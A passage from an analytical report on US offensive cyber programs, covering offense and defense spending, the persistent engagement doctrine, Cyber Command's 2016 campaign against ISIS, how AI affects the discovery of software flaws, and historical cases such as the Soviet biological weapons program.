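EternalBlue is an imperfect example of the harm offensive programs cause, because the NSA used it for spying. A spy agency would have a reason to keep software flaws secret even if the government gave up offensive operations, so giving them up would remove only part of the risk. The case is still good evidence that stockpiling secret flaws can lead to large losses, and it influenced the debate over when the government should tell companies about them.

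### Spending on offense and defense

Critics also argue that the United States spends far too much on attacking other countries' networks and too little on protecting its own. In 2017, senior intelligence officials told Reuters that about 90 percent of federal spending on cyber programs went to offense. But they counted spying and listening to foreign communications as offense, so the figure is a poor measure of what the government spends on attacks.

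Under the Pentagon's own categories, however, offense accounted for well under half of its fiscal 2021 request for cyber activities. The request totaled $9.8 billion, of which $5.4 billion, or 55 percent, was for cybersecurity. Another $3.8 billion was for cyber operations, which can be offensive or defensive, and about $0.6 billion was for research.

Civilian agencies also spend a lot on security. Malone cites White House figures showing that the federal government spent $13.3 billion on protecting its information technology in 2011. If that had been only 10 percent of all cyber spending, offense would have cost about $120 billion, far more than the entire US intelligence budget that year. The officials who gave the 90 percent figure must have defined defense much more narrowly.

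No budget category would cleanly separate offense from defense or intelligence. Slayton notes that attackers and defenders need similar skills, and that one of the best ways to protect a network is to attack it under controlled conditions. Easttom explains that spies and attackers may also use the same routes into a network. The salary of someone who breaks into a Russian server could count as offense, defense or intelligence, depending on what they do once inside.

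A fair national comparison would also include what companies spend to protect themselves, so the available figures don't support a confident claim that the United States neglects defense in favor of offense. A better test would be whether the government would prevent more harm by spending its next million dollars on attack tools or on security. Some evidence favors security. According to a Government Accountability Office study cited in the Cato paper, Pentagon testers found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development from 2012 to 2017, often with simple tools.

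### The case for persistent engagement

Supporters of the current US doctrine say critics judge single operations, when the benefit comes from many operations together. C4ISRNET's *Two years in, how has a new strategy changed cyber operations?* (2019) reports that before 2018 the Pentagon rarely or never used cyber operations as an open response to an attack. Under the new policy, Cyber Command works inside foreign networks to stop attacks before they happen.

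Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed the theory behind this doctrine. They argue that states are in constant contact in cyberspace, where each can always probe the others' systems for weaknesses, so a state that waits for an attack gives up the initiative. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* says a state can succeed by making gains or by limiting its rivals' gains, neither of which requires a concession. The theory also predicts that repeated contact will teach rivals which actions the other side will not tolerate, making cyberspace more stable.

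In this invented example, a rival spends 100 a year on operations that cost 1 each, so it carries out 100 of them. Cyber Command then exposes the rival's tools and disrupts its servers, which raises the cost of each operation to 1.25. The rival can now afford only 80 operations, a fall of a fifth, even though it has conceded nothing and no single US action was decisive.

Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, look for such a decline and find no obvious one after eight years. They say the consequences of rivals' cyber campaigns keep getting worse, and that Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no victories. They accept that disrupting rivals might be a sound way to operate, but doubt it leads to stability, because the main powers have incompatible goals and each sees its own actions as acceptable and the others'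 as treachery.

The lack of a decline counts against the doctrine but does not show that it has failed. If the rival in the example increased its budget from 100 to 125, it would again carry out 100 operations, but without the US effort it would have carried out 125. Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening, because they don't know how much rivals spend or what those rivals would have done without the US effort.

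The same uncertainty would also let supporters defend the doctrine whatever happened. Healey and Snyder complain that if attacks don't fall, the only response under the theory is to do more of the same. In 2018, Healey asked for deadlines and criteria for failure. Without these, officials can always say that they need a little more time and freedom to act, whether they honestly believe it or are escalating their commitment.

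Healey and Snyder offer diplomacy as an alternative. After sustained US pressure that began around 2013, China greatly reduced its theft of commercial secrets, and the security company FireEye confirmed the decline. But the US response also included covert retaliation, according to the Cato paper, so diplomacy may not fully explain the decline.

Supporters of persistent engagement can fairly count intelligence as another benefit. Hackers inside a rival's network can learn its plans and study its tools, then warn potential victims. But a program that only spied could provide much of the same information. Attacking can also reduce the intelligence collected, because a target that notices damage is likely to look for the intruder and close off access.

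### Options short of war and support for conventional forces

Smeets thinks the most important benefit of offensive cyber capabilities is that they give leaders another option. He quotes a book by the journalist David Sanger, which says President George W. Bush complained that his only choices were to let Iran get a nuclear bomb or go to war to stop it. Stuxnet gave him a third choice, and it was also meant to persuade Israel not to launch an airstrike that could start a wider war.

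If Stuxnet made war less likely, it was probably worth far more than the delay it caused. For example, if a war would have cost the United States $100 billion and the operation cost $300 million, reducing the chance of war by only 0.3 percentage points would have covered the cost. Nobody can measure such a small change, so this benefit could be large enough to justify the program or could be zero.

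Other states also seem to use cyber operations in place of force. After Turkey shot down a Russian fighter, attackers flooded Turkish banks and government websites with traffic, which was much less dangerous than a missile strike. But an easier option could tempt leaders to act when they would otherwise have done nothing.

Cyber operations may be more useful alongside conventional forces. In 2007, non-stealth Israeli aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syrian air defenses did not detect them. Smeets cites reports that Israel had fed the defenses a false picture of the sky. In 2008, attacks on Georgian websites and networks coincided with a Russian invasion and made it harder for Georgia to organize its forces.

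The benefit of a cyber attack depends on how much the wider operation relies on it. In Georgia, Russian troops could have advanced without it. In Syria, if the reports are right, the aircraft depended on the deception, which made it more valuable but meant its failure could have been disastrous. Smeets also warns that maintaining battlefield tools is expensive because a military needs different ones for different targets. US Cyber Command's campaign against ISIS had mixed results, so these examples do not establish how often such attacks help.

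### The Venezuela operation

The most prominent recent example is Operation Absolute Resolve, the US raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* says more than 200 special operations troops took part and no US personnel died. Parts of Caracas lost power, and RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* quotes President Trump as saying the lights went off "due to a certain expertise we have." General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies helped clear a path for the raid by "layering different effects."

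Neither man said that a cyber attack had caused the blackout. Venezuela's state power company said the operation had knocked out substations around Caracas, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). CyberScoop reported that accounts from the city showed serious physical damage to at least three substations. Experts who reviewed this material said the damage alone could explain the blackout, though cyber operations might still have played a part.

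Hackers could have cut the power before the physical attacks, or bombs alone could have cut it. Cyber Command could also have helped in ways unrelated to the blackout. It told Axios only that it was "proud to support" the operation, which doesn't show which of these happened.

CSIS gives much of the credit for the raid to intelligence about Maduro's daily routine, so even proof of a cyber attack on the power grid would not show how much the attack contributed. The raid is reasonable evidence that commanders consider cyber effects useful enough to include in an important operation, but it can't support an estimate of their value. Because the opponent was much weaker than China or Russia, the raid also provides little evidence of how the same methods would work against either country.

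### AI and the cost of finding flaws

Most of this evidence dates from when skilled people found software flaws slowly. AI can now find them quickly, which lowers the cost of one of the main tasks in both attack and defense. Scholars had not agreed on which side had the advantage even before this change, though most seem to favor offense (*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, 2025).

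*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) draws on Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's 2019 finding that more investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when both invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot. A simple model shows why. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and each side has the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. The probability of this is p(1 − p) for each flaw, and the probability that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

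| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Once both sides find almost every flaw, few such openings remain. But the defender benefits only if it uses the new tools too, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* stresses that many organizations may not. If the attacker finds 90 percent of the flaws while the defender still finds 10 percent, the attacker is almost certain to get in.

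The model also assumes that defenders fix flaws immediately. In practice, vendors can take months to release a fix, and customers then have to install it. If AI shortens the search for flaws but not these delays, attackers will have more time to use what they find. Healey and Snyder expect AI to make the most destructive attacks more plausible, which they think could make deterrence through mutual vulnerability slightly more likely to work in cyberspace than it has been so far.

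AI could make a stockpile of secret flaws less valuable. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone else finds and fixes a flaw, it lasts 20 years on average. If the chance rises to 50 percent, it lasts two. A cyber force would then have to replace its tools much more often, although each replacement might be cheaper. Keeping a flaw secret would also become riskier, since a rival with similar AI could find and use it before anyone fixed it.

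AI would probably reduce the cost of physical sabotage by a smaller amount. It could make the programming behind an operation like Stuxnet cheaper, but the attackers would still need to know how the machines at a particular plant work. If Slayton is right that this knowledge was the main expense, finding software flaws faster would save only part of the cost.

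## How US Cyber Command grew after mixed results

Internal records, unlike counts of incidents, can show what officials knew about a program's results when they decided to expand it. The government has released parts of its reviews of US Cyber Command's 2016 operation against ISIS, the jihadist group that then held territory in Iraq and Syria. The command judged the operation a success, but the defense secretary who had pushed for cyber attacks on ISIS was disappointed with the command's work. In 2018 the command gained a higher rank and looser rules for approving its operations.

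### A command beside the NSA

Cyber Command grew out of a small defensive office. In a 1997 exercise, about 25 NSA hackers broke into the computers of several US military commands so easily that the exercise ended after four days instead of two weeks. The next year the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks, with 19 planned posts. In 2000 the task force also became responsible for attacks, but the Pentagon later split defense and attack between separate organizations.

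An intrusion helped reunite the military's cyber attack and defense missions. In October 2008 the NSA discovered the first known breach of the military's classified networks, which the organization defending them had missed. The NSA devised a software fix within a day, which strengthened its case for controlling both missions. In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced a Cyber Command that would combine the two, and said he intended the NSA's director to lead it as well. The new command answered to Strategic Command, which also runs the country's nuclear forces, until it became a top-level command in May 2018.

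Both rivalry and organizational interest fit this history. The intrusions were real, and the NSA gained authority by responding well to one of them.

The same person leads the NSA and Cyber Command, whose goals for an enemy computer may conflict. The NSA usually wants to stay hidden and keep collecting information, while Cyber Command may want to shut the computer down. A single leader can settle such conflicts quickly and give Cyber Command the use of the NSA's skills, but may also favor the NSA's mission. According to the New York Times article *U.S. Cyberweapons, Used Against Iran and North Korea, Are a Disappointment*, former Obama administration officials complained that both organizations were too focused on traditional spying and on elaborate sabotage of the kind used against Iran.

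In late 2012 the command began setting training standards for a planned force of 133 teams with more than 6,200 people. It had 133 teams by April 2022 and planned to add 14, according to GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025). By the end of 2024, organizations aligned with the command had 14,542 military and civilian personnel and 6,285 contractors. The 2024 figures include headquarters staff and people who run networks, so comparing them with the planned 6,200 overstates how much the teams have grown.

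### The 2016 campaign against ISIS

Nextgov's *Carter calls on Cybercom to intensify online push against ISIS* (2016) reports that Defense Secretary Ash Carter visited Cyber Command in January 2016, nearly a year and a half into the US war against ISIS, to demand more online attacks on the group. He told senators that the aims were to interrupt ISIS's command and control, its movement of money, its hold over civilians and its recruiting abroad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM's First Combat Operation*.

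*Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) traces the planning through declassified orders. In May 2016 the military created Joint Task Force Ares to develop malware and other tools that could damage or destroy ISIS's networks, computers and phones. General Paul Nakasone, the head of the Army's cyber forces, led the task force. Planners had a written concept for Operation Glowing Symphony by September 12, and the military authorized the operation on November 8.

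Glowing Symphony covered only part of what Carter wanted. It targeted the ISIS media operation, which spread propaganda and attracted recruits. The task force worked with the FBI, the NSA and foreign partners, and coordinated its attacks with the offensive to retake the Iraqi city of Mosul. Because ISIS relied on computers in many countries, including US allies, the hackers had to work far outside the war zone. Cyber Command called this its most complex offensive operation up to that time.

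### Two verdicts on the results

Cyber Command reviewed the operation after 30 days and again after 120. For such reviews, US military doctrine distinguishes measures of performance, which track whether friendly forces carried out their tasks, from measures of effectiveness, which track whether the enemy's behavior or capability changed. A planning document, U.S. Cyber Command (2016), has a separate framework for each.

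The command was most confident about performance. Its *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING* rated the execution of its tasks "successful overall." All but two of the indicators it evaluated received the top rating, and the command wrote that one of the two shortfalls had not harmed the mission. The *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING* again rated task execution "successful overall."

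Cyber Command was less certain about the effect on ISIS. After 30 days it concluded that the operation had made the group spend time and resources, but that the full impact was "difficult to assess." It described one effect as limited and temporary. After 120 days it reported further disruption and a "significant reduction" in something censors have blacked out. Both reviews recommended that future operations have measurable criteria for effectiveness, based on what intelligence could realistically detect, which suggests that the command had trouble measuring the effects of this operation.

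In October 2017, Carter wrote in *A Lasting Defeat*, a Belfer Center report on the campaign against ISIS, that Cyber Command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques." CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* quotes him as "largely disappointed" in the command's effectiveness.

| Verdict | Period covered | Main subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
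| Cyber Command, first review | First 30 days of the operation | Whether the teams completed their tasks | Successful, but full impact hard to assess |
| Cyber Command, second review | First 120 days of the operation | Whether the teams completed their tasks | Successful, but limited without policy changes |
| Carter | His time as defense secretary, 2015 to January 2017 | The command's effectiveness against ISIS | Largely disappointing |

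These verdicts can all be accurate, because hackers can complete every task on a list without doing much damage to the enemy. Carter's view is better evidence about the war as a whole, since he was judging whether the command had helped defeat ISIS. But he left office about ten weeks after Glowing Symphony was authorized, so he saw little of it while in charge. He was also responsible for the command during the period he criticized, which gave him a reason to blame the people under him.

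Joshua Geltzer, a former White House counterterrorism official, gave a more balanced account. He told the Times that some of the work had an impact, but that there was "no steady stream of jaw-dropping stuff" of the kind some people had expected.

Outside data provide weak evidence that the operation worked. Martelle cites research by Audrey Alexander of George Washington University on English-language extremist activity on Twitter. From February 2016 the activity fluctuated around a declining trend, then dropped sharply in November, when the operation was authorized, and had not recovered when the data ended in April 2017. However, ISIS was also losing ground in Mosul at that time, and Twitter was closing accounts, so the timing doesn't show how much of the drop Cyber Command caused.

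Another use of cyber attacks in the same war had a clearer benefit. General Stephen Townsend described how US forces interfered with communications from an ISIS headquarters in Iraq. The group's leaders had to move to backup command posts, which revealed where those posts were, and US forces then struck the posts. Martelle doesn't present this operation as part of Glowing Symphony, but it shows that cyber attacks could help conventional forces even if the larger campaign fell short.

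The reviews also contain a hint that the operation had a strategic downside. In a heavily censored passage, Cyber Command wrote that an adversary had "exploited" some opportunity related to the operation, and that risking critical infrastructure or capabilities unnecessarily in later operations would be unwise. CyberScoop interprets this as a possible close call with ISIS. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) raises the possibility that Russia or Syria had been watching. The command declined to comment.

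### How the lessons became requests

Many of the lessons in the two reviews were requests for more freedom to act. The command wanted a faster way to settle objections from other agencies, because existing procedures could not meet the demand for "speed, scale, and scope." It wanted regional commanders to be freer to ask for its help. After 120 days, it warned that its ability to challenge ISIS would remain limited unless the defense secretary's office made significant policy changes. It also argued that planning would improve with more resources for one part of its work, which is redacted.

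The command expected to run more operations of this kind and recommended treating its attacks on ISIS media as part of a sustained campaign instead of a single effort. Even earlier, around the time Glowing Symphony won approval, the command's targeting staff gave a briefing that called for incorporating lessons from the ISIS mission into the doctrine for all US forces (Martelle, 2019). Little evidence about Glowing Symphony's results could have existed by then.

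The command treated its successes as a reason to do more and its limits as a reason to seek more authority. By that reasoning, almost any result would have supported expansion. But these reviews were meant to improve an operation already under way, and an honest staff with no interest in growth might have made the same requests. The problem is that no one seems to have published an outside review of whether the effort was worth its cost.

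Some of the lessons were about the command's own failings, which it would have had little reason to record if it had only wanted more authority. It had planned to copy data from ISIS servers but could not store or process the terabytes it collected. It found that following established standards for checking targets should have saved time. C4ISRNet's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020) reports that the team also could not easily get updated versions of its checklists.

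Cyber Command also fixed some of its early problems. In 2016 its arrangements for avoiding conflicts with other agencies' operations were "too immature," according to C4ISRNet's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020), but it later adopted the recommended procedures. This ordinary learning supports the view that early disappointments were a poor guide to what the command could eventually do.

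### Were other agencies to blame?

Carter and the command both partly blamed other agencies for the trouble. Carter complained that when Cyber Command did produce something useful, intelligence agencies tended to delay or block it to protect their own spying. He wrote that he would have understood this if they had been providing a steady supply of useful intelligence, but they weren't (quoted in C4ISRNet).

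At least one agency formally objected to the operation before it began, which caused delays. Cyber Command took the objections it could not resolve to the defense secretary, and senior officials from several departments then met to settle them. In the 30-day review, the command wrote that the time this took had "prevented" it from doing something as originally planned, but what that was is redacted. It also wrote that the officials had resolved the objections in a way that preserved the timing needed for "the desired effect." If so, the delay may not have mattered much, though Volz could not determine how long it lasted or how significant it was.

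The dates also suggest that this dispute explains only part of the problem. By Martelle's timeline, the military first ordered cyber support for the war in March 2015, more than 19 months before Glowing Symphony's authorization. In April 2016, more than a year later, the command's briefing on the mission was still very general. The authorization came only eight weeks after the written concept of September 12. Other agencies may have discouraged earlier plans too, but the command was probably responsible for some of the delay.

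The objections also had merit. Former officials told Volz that attacking the propaganda network could have deprived US allies of a source of intelligence on ISIS. Cabinet officials argued about whether to warn countries such as Germany before attacking computers on their territory. In 2017, Colonel Todd Stratton, an Air Force officer involved in the campaign, called this kind of argument "healthy in a lot of ways" because it makes the government decide when to kill an enemy and when to keep gathering intelligence from one.

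Delays by other agencies therefore explain some of the disappointment. But Carter's main complaint was that the command lacked effective weapons, which faster approval would not have supplied.

### The looser rules of 2018

Current and former officials told Volz that frustration with the approval process before Glowing Symphony helped persuade the Trump administration to change it. Under the Obama administration's Presidential Policy Directive 20, offensive operations reportedly required the president's approval and consultation with other agencies. In 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The memorandum gave the Pentagon much more authority to approve operations itself, according to Defense Priorities' *Understanding and countering cyber threats*. The administration kept the new rules secret and withheld them from Congress. Dennis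 Crall, a Pentagon general, later described a process that defaults toward action.

An invented example shows the risk in each set of rules. Suppose an operation would bring the military a benefit of 30, but harm the intelligence agencies by 20 through lost information and the State Department by 25 through trouble with an ally. The country would lose 15 overall, but a command that counted only its own benefit would go ahead. If the benefit were 60, the country would gain 15, but either the intelligence agencies or the State Department would block the operation if given a veto and concerned only with their own losses.

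Under the old rules, objections could go up to the president, and the new rules still require some consultation. But the change gave more say to the organization that gets the credit for an attack, and less to the agencies that deal with many of its harmful effects. The government therefore became less likely to block a good operation and more likely to approve a harmful one.

If slow approvals were the main cause of weak results, those results should have improved after 2018. Officials told CyberScoop that the new process was much quicker and had brought "operational success," but they have not published a comparison of results before and after the change. Healey and Snyder doubt that the strategy these rules support has made cyberspace more stable.

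The people who changed the rules could have known that the earlier results were mixed, because they had access to the command's reviews and Carter's criticism was public. But Russia's interference in the 2016 US election was a strong reason to give the command more freedom. Nakasone, who became head of both Cyber Command and the NSA in 2018, presented Glowing Symphony as a precursor to the effort to protect that year's congressional elections from Russia. A command looking for a new purpose as ISIS weakened would have found the Russian threat convenient, though an official with no such interest could have made the same choice.

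### Why attack became the prestigious work

The command's growth also depended on the idea that hacking is a form of combat. In the US military, people who fight generally have more prestige and are more likely to be promoted than people who support them, so the officers who first built cyber units in the 1990s presented their work as warfighting. They were more successful in presenting attacks and the hunting of intruders this way than routine protection such as installing software fixes.

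The 609th Information Warfare Squadron, the Air Force's first such unit, formed in 1995. Its official history emphasizes defense, but its commander, Walter Rhoads, recalled that it spent most of its mission time on offense. In a 1998 exercise, the squadron's attackers obtained the day's plan for air operations before the Air Force had sent it out. Members had to serve on defense before they could move to attack. Scientists who observed the exercise for the National Research Council thought the squadron had its priorities backward, since defense was harder and more important. The NSA, by contrast, required people to practice breaking codes before they could design them.

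The preference for offense made sense for a new unit because commanders can see the results of a successful attack, but when defense succeeds, nothing happens.

The joint task force of 1998 had a similar bias. Its role was to fight intruders once they appeared. "We don't fix computers," its operations chief said in 1999. The military services strongly resisted giving it the job of preventing intrusions, according to a 1998 paper by Jason Healey, then an Air Force captain.

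Officers later tried to raise the status of maintenance by calling it warfighting too. In 2010 the Air Force moved more than 3,000 communications officers into a new cyberspace career field. Many of them still maintained networks, and some resented it. One officer wrote in a survey that everyone in the field should be "executing cyber operations," not "supporting and maintaining." Another complained that calling everything operations had made support a dirty word. Navy network specialists had fewer and fewer chances to command a unit, a problem that officers who conducted attack and active defense do not seem to have shared.

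Putting warfighting ahead of cybersecurity has probably harmed US security. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025) cites Slayton's view that a warrior culture led the military to set this priority and made it more vulnerable. In 2015 the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs traced about 80 percent of the Pentagon's cyber incidents to poor user practices, poor management of networks and data, and badly built networks. They ordered 11 corrective measures, most due in 2016, but seven were still incomplete by 2020.

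The Pentagon still assigns a great many people to maintenance. As many as 20,046 of the 60,763 people in GAO's count work in Air Force communications squadrons, which mainly build, run and protect networks. The history shows only that this work brings less status, which may affect who volunteers for it, who leads it and how quickly anyone fixes its problems.

### The Army's cyber branch

*Cultural Change in Military Organizations* examines how the Army went further than the other services in 2014 by creating a separate cyber branch. The Army had usually absorbed new technology into existing branches, as when it turned the horse cavalry into a tank force. It could likewise have left hackers in its intelligence and communications branches.

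Cyber threats don't fully explain the Army's decision to create a cyber branch, because all the services faced the same threats and organized differently. The Navy created a cyber career field only after Congress intervened, nearly ten years later. Competition had some influence, since Army leaders thought they were behind the Air Force. But *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* attributes the decision mainly to a small group of officers, many of them at West Point, who had been campaigning for a branch since at least 2009.

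These officers deliberately made hacking look like ground combat. They wrote about "maneuvering in cyberspace" and compared cyber attacks to artillery. They designed a badge with crossed lightning bolts to resemble the infantry's crossed rifles, and preferred the name "Cyber" to "Cyber Corps" because Army support branches often have "Corps" in their names. The Army accepted most of this and designated cyber a combat branch.

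The group had much less success in changing how the Army promotes people. It wanted technical experts to stay in one kind of job for decades and have influence regardless of rank. But the Army still mainly promotes officers for commanding units, so skilled hackers have to move into command to advance. Jen Buckner, a retired general who had led the Army's cyber school, asked what to do with "a guy with a PhD in quantum from Stanford," whom the Army would usually assign to lead a platoon.

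This system rewards an officer for leading an organization, whether or not its tools work. It also drives out some of the people who make the tools. According to an article in War on the Rocks, many of the military's best hackers join to carry out attacks that would be illegal in a private job, but too many leave after their required service. A command could therefore keep growing while losing the skills it most needs.

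The study relies heavily on interviews with the branch's founders and on their writings, so it may exaggerate their influence. It also doesn't show that they wanted a branch mainly to advance their careers. They may have believed the Army would lose battles without one, and combat status served both that concern and their careers.

Later promotions are only weak evidence about career incentives. Nakasone led the task force against ISIS and later rose to lead Cyber Command. Timothy Haugh, the command's intelligence director in 2017, answered Carter's criticism by citing "enormous strides," and he also went on to lead the command. But the Obama administration's frustration over ISIS was one factor in its effort to remove Admiral Michael Rogers, who led the command during the campaign. Although Rogers stayed until 2018, the attempt shows that weak results could threaten a career. A study of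 whether the military rewards expansion over results would need to include officers who recommended smaller programs.

### Officers who held back

Senior officers' early caution is the best evidence that the military does not always prefer attack. A 2024 study of more than a decade of their public statements found that many cyber leaders were skeptical of offensive operations and favored restraint in using them. The study attributes their caution to the influence of two older communities, signals intelligence and nuclear strategy. Cyber Command had close ties to both because it shared a commander with the NSA and reported to Strategic Command for its first eight years.

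These ties could encourage restraint, because spies lose their access if someone uses it for an attack, and nuclear officers spend their careers preparing weapons they hope never to use. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* quotes an Army civilian who remembered the NSA's priorities as secrecy, collecting intelligence and "taking minimal risk."

These findings are a serious problem for theories such as Posen's, in which all military organizations favor offense for much the same reasons. They are less of a problem for the broader view that organizations act in their own interest. An intelligence agency that opposes an attack to protect its own access is also defending its mission. Organizational interest may therefore have discouraged cyber attacks while the NSA had the most influence, and encouraged them as Cyber Command became more independent.

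Public statements also don't fully show what officers wanted. The same study found that the language of restraint continued to influence public discussion even after the military had adopted more offensive strategies. In top secret reviews of Glowing Symphony, the command asked for faster approval and broader authority. The officers' public caution may still have been sincere, since they might have been wary of starting a cyber conflict with Russia or China while wanting more freedom to attack ISIS.

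### A large force and more demand

Across the wider military, GAO found 434 organizations that conduct cyberspace operations, with 60,763 military and civilian personnel and 9,501 contractors. Another 70 organizations support them. The Pentagon had no ready way of identifying all these groups, so GAO sent questions to 134 organizations and then found 360 more.

Cyber Command accounts for a minority of this workforce, with about a quarter of the personnel and two-thirds of the contractors. The workforce figures and the Pentagon's cyber budget both cover defense and running networks as well as attack. The budget request rose from $9.8 billion in fiscal 2021 to $14.5 billion in fiscal 2025.

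GAO found possible overlap in training and among the 23 organizations that provide cybersecurity to other parts of the Pentagon. The training courses are a good example of organizational interest. In 2015 a Senate committee discouraged the services from building separate programs. The Pentagon assigned the Army to develop two joint courses, but the other services later developed similar ones, partly because nobody in the defense secretary's office was checking. Officials acknowledged that the services had an incentive to do this, since each must align its training with its own objectives. The similar courses also have an innocent explanation, because the law requires each service to train its own forces, and the Air Force told GAO that the joint standards did not fully meet its needs.

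Some members of Congress want to reorganize the workforce into a separate Cyber Force. Stassis (2026), in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*, reports that a plan two Washington think tanks examined would take at least a year to carry out. Lonergan and Montgomery (2026), in *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, insist that creating a new service would not be a judgment on Cyber Command's performance. That may be fair to the command, but it means Congress could approve a $10 billion reorganization without deciding how well the present force has worked.

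The Pentagon's main argument for further growth is that commanders want more than the force can provide. Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Sutton said her office's single priority was to expand the options available to the president and the defense secretary. The Pentagon has also requested much more money for the command's AI work. GAO sent its recommendations to look for savings in training and cybersecurity to Sutton's office.

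High demand for cyber operations is some evidence of their military value, because commanders have limited time to plan and would probably stop requesting operations that never helped. But commanders don't pay for the operations from their own budgets, so they have a reason to request any that might be useful.

In this invented example, commanders request ten operations, worth 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. They request all ten because the operations are free to them, but the force can carry out only five.

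| Full cost of each operation | Requests made | Requests worth their cost | Operations the force can carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 65 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

If each operation costs 25, the force is too small, because three worthwhile requests go unmet. If each costs 65, including lost intelligence and other strategic harms, the force is already too large. Demand is twice the supply in both cases, so Sutton's statement is consistent with either.

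The Pentagon could learn more by recording what happened after it refused a request. The shortage would not matter much if commanders usually found another way to do the job at little extra cost, but the case for a larger force would be strong if missions failed or troops faced greater danger. The Pentagon could also give each commander a fixed number of operations per year, so that they would have to choose the most valuable ones.

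## Histories of programs that continued and programs that ended

US Cyber Command kept growing, so its history can't show what might have stopped it. Comparing programs that ended with programs that survived is more useful. This section covers seven programs that were active between the 1960s and the 2000s. For each one, it describes when people learned of the costs, who could have stopped the program, who gained from it, what rivals were doing, and what happened.

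In each of two pairs of programs, one ended and the other continued under the same leader. In 1969 President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons program but went ahead with multiple-warhead missiles. Twenty years later, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to end the V-22 and A-12 aircraft programs but succeeded only with the A-12.

### Biological weapons

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in the spring of 1969. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to attack with biological weapons. Their opponents argued that these weapons were too slow and unpredictable to have much military use, that nuclear weapons already deterred biological attacks, and that US research could make it easier for poorer states to arm themselves. Nixon sided with the opponents on November 25, 1969, and kept only defensive research.

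The US biological weapons program had few defenders outside a small part of the military. According to CISSM, a University of Maryland research center, the government destroyed the program's stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities. Some became cancer laboratories, which gave part of the staff other work and probably reduced resistance to ending the program.

At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a much larger program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and attributes it largely to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. He wanted the state to invest in modern biotechnology, where Soviet science was far behind, and probably concluded that the military was the quickest source of money. He reportedly said that the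 party's leaders would never pay for medicine, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas cautions that the quotation may be apocryphal.

The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program. In the late 1960s, some of his colleagues in the Defense Ministry thought the program was ineffective, and unnecessary now that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing. Smirnov could use Ovchinnikov's proposals to argue for expanding a program he might otherwise have lost.

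Nixon's decision should have helped Smirnov's critics, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons. Military intelligence also habitually exaggerated US capabilities, which helped generals and arms makers get money for projects they favored. The Politburo could have stopped the program, but under Leonid Brezhnev it left most military decisions to the Defense Ministry. A Soviet analyst later recalled "essentially no political oversight" of what the military chose to build.

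A secret Soviet decree in 1971 created Biopreparat, an organization that looked civilian but worked for the military. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, then violated it by continuing to expand its program. The United States and the Soviet Union had removed on-site verification and a ban on research from Britain's draft of the treaty, which lowered a violator's risk of discovery. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) says the program had 40 to 50 facilities.

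The Soviet program grew after the United States stopped its own, whereas it should have shrunk if rivalry alone had driven it. This growth is some of the best evidence in these cases for organizational interest. But the senior officials who approved the program may have believed the false reports about the United States. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that a US disinformation campaign had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports a narrower finding from his book with Zilinskas, that the Soviet Union increased production of at least one weapon because it wrongly thought the United States was doing so.

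The Soviet Union also had military reasons for its biological weapons program. The General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in overall strength, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. However, the program could not deter anyone because it was secret. The first defector revealed it in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and ordered it shut down. Russia has since withdrawn the admission, and its military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders.

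The Soviet documents are still classified, and the scientists who spoke to Zilinskas and Leitenberg lacked the clearance to know how the top leaders reached their decision. This account of Ovchinnikov's and Smirnov's motives is therefore partly inference.

### Missiles with several warheads

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. *MIRV* (1976), a technical history of the US program, says the United States adopted MIRVs mainly to get through missile defenses and cover a growing number of targets.

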